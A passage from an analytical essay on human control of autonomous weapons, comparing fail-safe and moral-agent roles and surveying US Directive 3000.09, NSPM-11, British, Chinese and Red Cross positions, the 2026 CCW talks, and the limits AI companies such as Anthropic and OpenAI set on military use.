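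Assigning the fail-safe and moral-agent roles to different people could easily separate knowledge of the weapon from a sense of responsibility for the attack. The officer who signs a directive might feel responsible without understanding how little the munition can detect. The operator might understand this but consider the morality of the attack the officer's responsibility. Advance planning helps only if the officer learns what the operator knows.

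Wood objects to the tracking condition with the example of a thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable, and so cools the room when he wears a thick sweater. A colleague visits whose medical condition makes the cold dangerous. The thermostat does not respond to this moral reason, but Wood thinks it is still under its owner's control, and that the owner has failed in his duty by forgetting his guest.

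On Wood's view, a commander may have control over a munition that cannot recognise a school, and he is to blame for using it near one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view implies that a commander who wants to spare schools does not have meaningful control over the munition there. Both views imply that he should not have launched it. The disagreement matters more when the commander could not have foreseen the danger. The thermostat's owner only had to remember his guest, but no commander could have known that families would reach the barn after the launch.

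### When the operator takes the blame

Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in a difficult situation on the motorway. The driver has neither the time nor the awareness to act, but is formally in charge when the car crashes.

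Devitt calls a soldier in this position a "cooked apple". The soldier is sane and willing, but his part in the system is so reduced that he no longer has real power to decide. Bad apples, by contrast, know their duty and deliberately ignore it, and mad apples can no longer keep it clear in their minds. Devitt does not think the cooked apple is responsible for the result.

Giving one operator both roles makes this outcome more likely. He is officially the moral agent, so the record shows that he approved the attack. In practice he may be a fail-safe with a few seconds to act and no source of information except the machine. A moral crumple zone is also a bad solution to the responsibility gap, because it holds the wrong person responsible for a death. An army that wants to show that somebody is accountable may find it easiest to name the operator.

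Fear of blame can also make people worse fail-safes. Devitt suggests that operators who cannot keep up with a fast system may avoid intervening, even when things seem to be going badly, so that nobody can blame them. Petrov had a similar incentive to pass the warning on.

Operators do not always take the blame, as the Patriot losses of 2003 show. Elish's idea describes a risk, and only a study of many investigations could show how often the person nearest the machine is blamed for its faults.

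Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a fairer way to assign responsibility, using the example of a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he skips the check, responsibility for an accident may trace back to him. If he could not have discovered the problem, it may trace back to designers or inspectors, who have a duty to make such checks possible. Likewise, if an operator reports that his screen shows too little to judge a target and his superiors tell him to carry on, he has a good case that they are responsible.

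Moving the decision to an earlier stage does not remove the danger. Devitt points out that commanders are not free enough to be morally responsible for what they sign when they receive only part of the relevant information because somebody wants a particular answer. A directive signed under those conditions could make the commander the crumple zone, who takes the blame without being morally responsible.

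### Moral injury

Operators can suffer over a wrongful death even if nobody blames them. Alexander's argument that working closely with a machine can lead to moral injury is theoretical, and it would take studies of serving operators to show how common and how severe such injury is.

It is plausible, though, because people often feel responsible for harm that was not their fault. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander will not, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. An operator who misses the one bad proposal in 25 shifts may likewise take little comfort in hearing that anyone would have missed it.

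It is less clear which arrangement would protect people best. Devitt thinks commanders, though physically safer than soldiers in combat, face a serious risk of moral injury if their autonomous systems cause unintended harm. She expects the risk to be much lower when a war is just and commanders can decide freely and act lawfully. Van Diggelen and colleagues say drone pilots often suffer emotionally from killing people at long range, and suggest that keeping control until the last moment may help prevent this.

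Both proposals assume that more control makes people suffer less, though it could also make them suffer more. An operator who can stop an attack has more chances to prevent a death he would regret, but he may also feel more responsible for the deaths he allows. Researchers could test this by comparing operators who approve each attack with officers who launch weapons under limits set in advance. Until they do, operators' welfare is a weak argument for either arrangement.

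## Which of the two roles do current military rules protect?

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets out some of the most detailed government rules for dividing this work between people and machines. It replaced a version from 2012.

### Directive 3000.09

The directive's central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Exercising that judgment is mainly the role of a moral agent. A related rule requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to follow the law of war.

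Other rules serve the fail-safe role. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), as reproduced by AGORA, requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". Where a weapon uses AI, the Department of Defense must also be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

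The rules therefore require that someone be able to stop the weapon, but not that anyone watch it. A weapon that shuts itself down when it exceeds its limits would satisfy the rule about time and area without any human fail-safe. A weapon can still go wrong within those limits, as when the munition found a radar truck beside a barn full of families while inside its district and its three hours.

Supervision affects how much scrutiny a weapon gets before it enters service. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before fielding. Exemptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people. A C-RAM gun in a supervised automatic mode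 seems to qualify. In effect, the Defense Department accepts a human fail-safe where the target raises hardly any moral question.

The directive applies only to weapons. This presumably leaves out software that recommends targets to people, although a person with only seconds to review each target may have little influence over the result. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

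### Why nobody has to approve each attack

The Pentagon sometimes describes the directive as if it required a human in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

The text does not require a person to approve every attack. It explains how officials may approve autonomous weapons, and there would be none to review if every attack needed a person's approval. The central rule is also about design. Weapons must allow people to exercise "appropriate" judgement over the use of force, which includes deciding when, where and why to launch a weapon. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on these weapons, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right level of human judgement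 differs between weapons, settings and even the functions of a single weapon.

Some flexibility makes sense because a rule strict enough for a planned strike on a town would keep a ship's crew from firing fast enough at a salvo of missiles.

Deveraux argues more broadly, in his January 2026 monograph for the US Army War College, that a human is always in the loop because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. Whether the loop seems to include a human depends on where one starts to trace it. He argues that a trained and certified staff that has planned a lawful attack has already exercised the judgement needed to launch, as it would with other destructive munitions. He also warns against reserving the decision to launch for unnecessarily senior commanders. He cites precedents, such as mines and missile defences, in which the US military has long left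 part of the killing to machines that nobody directly supervises.

Deveraux objects that the directive covers in detail how to get a weapon approved for development but gives little guidance on how to use it. He wants the department to certify the people who plan for and use autonomous weapons, and to make them complete a checklist of restrictions for each mission. Unintended engagements would be investigated and perhaps recorded in a mishap database like the one the department keeps for aviation.

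Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive's wording as ambiguous and thought the 2023 revision had missed a chance to clarify it. The directive sets no minimum for "appropriate" judgement, and the department that must follow the rule also decides what is appropriate, so the rule is hard to break. Deveraux's account has a similar weakness. If people control a weapon because they designed it, gave it a task and chose where to use it, then they also control a landmine that kills a farmer thirty years after the war. Deveraux would need restrictions to prevent such cases, but he would leave most restrictions to the planners of each operation.

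He is right that approving each attack is a poor test of human judgement, as the evidence on rushed reviews shows. But the people in his framework do nearly all their work before launch. With time and good information, they can act as moral agents at that stage, but they have little chance to act as fail-safes. An operator with a working link to the weapon might prevent a mistaken attack, while an investigation afterwards may prevent only later ones.

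### Orders to revise the directive

On 5 June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and review it every year. The update was still pending in July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for revising the directive's definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update since. The secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so they may see a new version before the public does. Until a new version is published, the 2023 wording is the best guide to American policy.

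The memorandum suggests what a revision might emphasise. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines a controllable system as one whose workings and results people can monitor and, where necessary, correct. This is close to a definition of a fail-safe, although software could do much of the monitoring. The memorandum's policy section does not mention human judgement over the use of force. It holds commanders accountable for preventing censorship and unlawful surveillance and for protecting civil liberties, but not for whom they attack.

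NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. In the new text, the Pentagon describes current practice as one in which a human initiates actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". With such systems, the person who now decides to attack would instead monitor attacks begun by the AI and interrupt them if necessary. The military would therefore give up the human's role as moral agent before the role as fail-safe. The Pentagon adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

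This is a forecast and does not authorise anyone to work that way now. The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That leaves open which decisions count as critical.

A week after the memorandum, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a rapid revision could compress testing and limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). His objections therefore cover both roles. Congress may intervene. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate's draft is more specific than the House version, which would tell the Pentagon to update the directive but leave it more discretion. The Senate's rules face an uncertain path through the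 full Congress.

### Britain and China

The British Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry explained that this could mean supervising the weapon in real time, or controlling it by setting its operating limits beforehand.

Someone supervising a weapon can act as a fail-safe, but an officer who sets its limits and then loses contact with it can act only as a moral agent. British policy guarantees that a person will do one of these jobs, but it doesn't guarantee both. Like the American directive, it lets officials decide what suits each weapon.

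China has put more weight on being able to stop the weapon. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed five characteristics of the weapons that concerned it:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can terminate them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately.
- They learn on their own, in ways that go beyond what people expected.

In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons with these characteristics. Acceptable ones could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control, could be suspended at any time, and complied with the law of war.

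China's requirement that a weapon can be suspended is a fail-safe rule, and it is firmer than the British one. But the proposed ban is narrow. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, any weapon with an off-switch would fall outside the ban. Few commanders would want a weapon that killed indiscriminately and could not be stopped, so China could support the ban and give up very little. The proposal also does not specify who should judge whether an attack is right.

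### The Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold and develop the law of war, has asked for much more. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it urged states in November to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC has held this position since 2021.

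The ban on unpredictable weapons is mainly about performance. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC argues that commanders who cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects will struggle to obey the rules that protect civilians. Better engineering could meet this objection by making those effects easier to predict and limit.

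The ICRC defends its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people partly on ethical grounds. The ban would apply even to a machine that never mistook a civilian for a soldier. It would protect the human's role as moral agent without requiring anyone to approve each attack, because only people could select other people as targets. The protection would be incomplete, because a weapon that targets tanks also kills their crews.

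For autonomous weapons that remain lawful, the ICRC's 2021 position calls for "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". This is clearly a fail-safe role, and it goes beyond the American directive by requiring someone to supervise.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under one of them, "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because people cannot transfer accountability to machines. This protects half of the moral-agent role, answering for an attack, but does not require anyone to judge each attack or be ready to stop it.

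The group of experts that runs the talks met in March 2026 and again from 31 August to 4 September. news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* reports that 128 states then agreed by consensus on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which had been one of the main points of dispute. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the group's final report sets out "elements for an instrument" that negotiators could use. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted states to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol.

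The CCW's review conference ended early on 21 November without a treaty. It gave the experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), relaying *The Guardian*, reports that Russia drew out the talks to obstruct tighter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but the CCW works by consensus, so a few can block one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

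Existing law therefore still applies to these weapons, and on Scharre's reading it requires no human decision. The texts that go beyond it differ in the human role they specify, but none requires a person to approve every attack.

| Text | A human who can stop the weapon | A human who makes the moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Someone must be able to stop it, but nobody has to watch | Yes, but possibly only before launch |
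| British policy, 2022 | One way to comply | Another way to comply, by setting limits in advance |
| Chinese proposals | Yes, at any time | Not specified |
| ICRC position | Yes, with supervision | Yes for attacks aimed at people, since machines could not select them |
| CCW principles, 2019 | Not required | Someone must answer for the decision |

### Limits set by AI companies

Some AI companies have set limits of their own. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System. The promise applied however well the weapons worked, which made it close to the ethical claim. Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

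The main dispute of 2026 involved Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In January, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make AI vendors accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic kept two restrictions, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the second in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough to power them. He offered to help the Pentagon with research to improve it. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day.

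Both of his reasons are about performance, even the one that mentions judgement, so neither would be a reason to refuse if a machine never did worse than a person. Anthropic's public case on weapons was therefore much closer to the fail-safe argument than to the claim that only humans should decide to kill.

The Pentagon's argument was about who has the authority to set limits on its use of AI. It did not claim that the technology was reliable enough. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic challenged in court.

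OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days. The contract language it published bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve each attack, so this clause adds little to the existing rules. OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones. This limit is more concrete, but it would not stop a model in the cloud from choosing targets for weapons elsewhere. CSIS wants the Pentagon to regulate that kind of software as a weapon.

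NSPM-11 has since made such limits riskier for companies. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though it allows exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026) describes this as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That may be slightly too strong, since one restriction in one contract is not clearly repeated conduct, but a company would be taking a risk by testing it.

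The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The rule guards against a supplier switching off a system during a battle, which could get soldiers killed. But it also prevents the company that built a system, which may be the first to notice a fault in it, from acting as a fail-safe on its own initiative.

The military therefore has to do the monitoring itself. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned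 with the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the three may not have decided yet. But the office that helps teach those guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.
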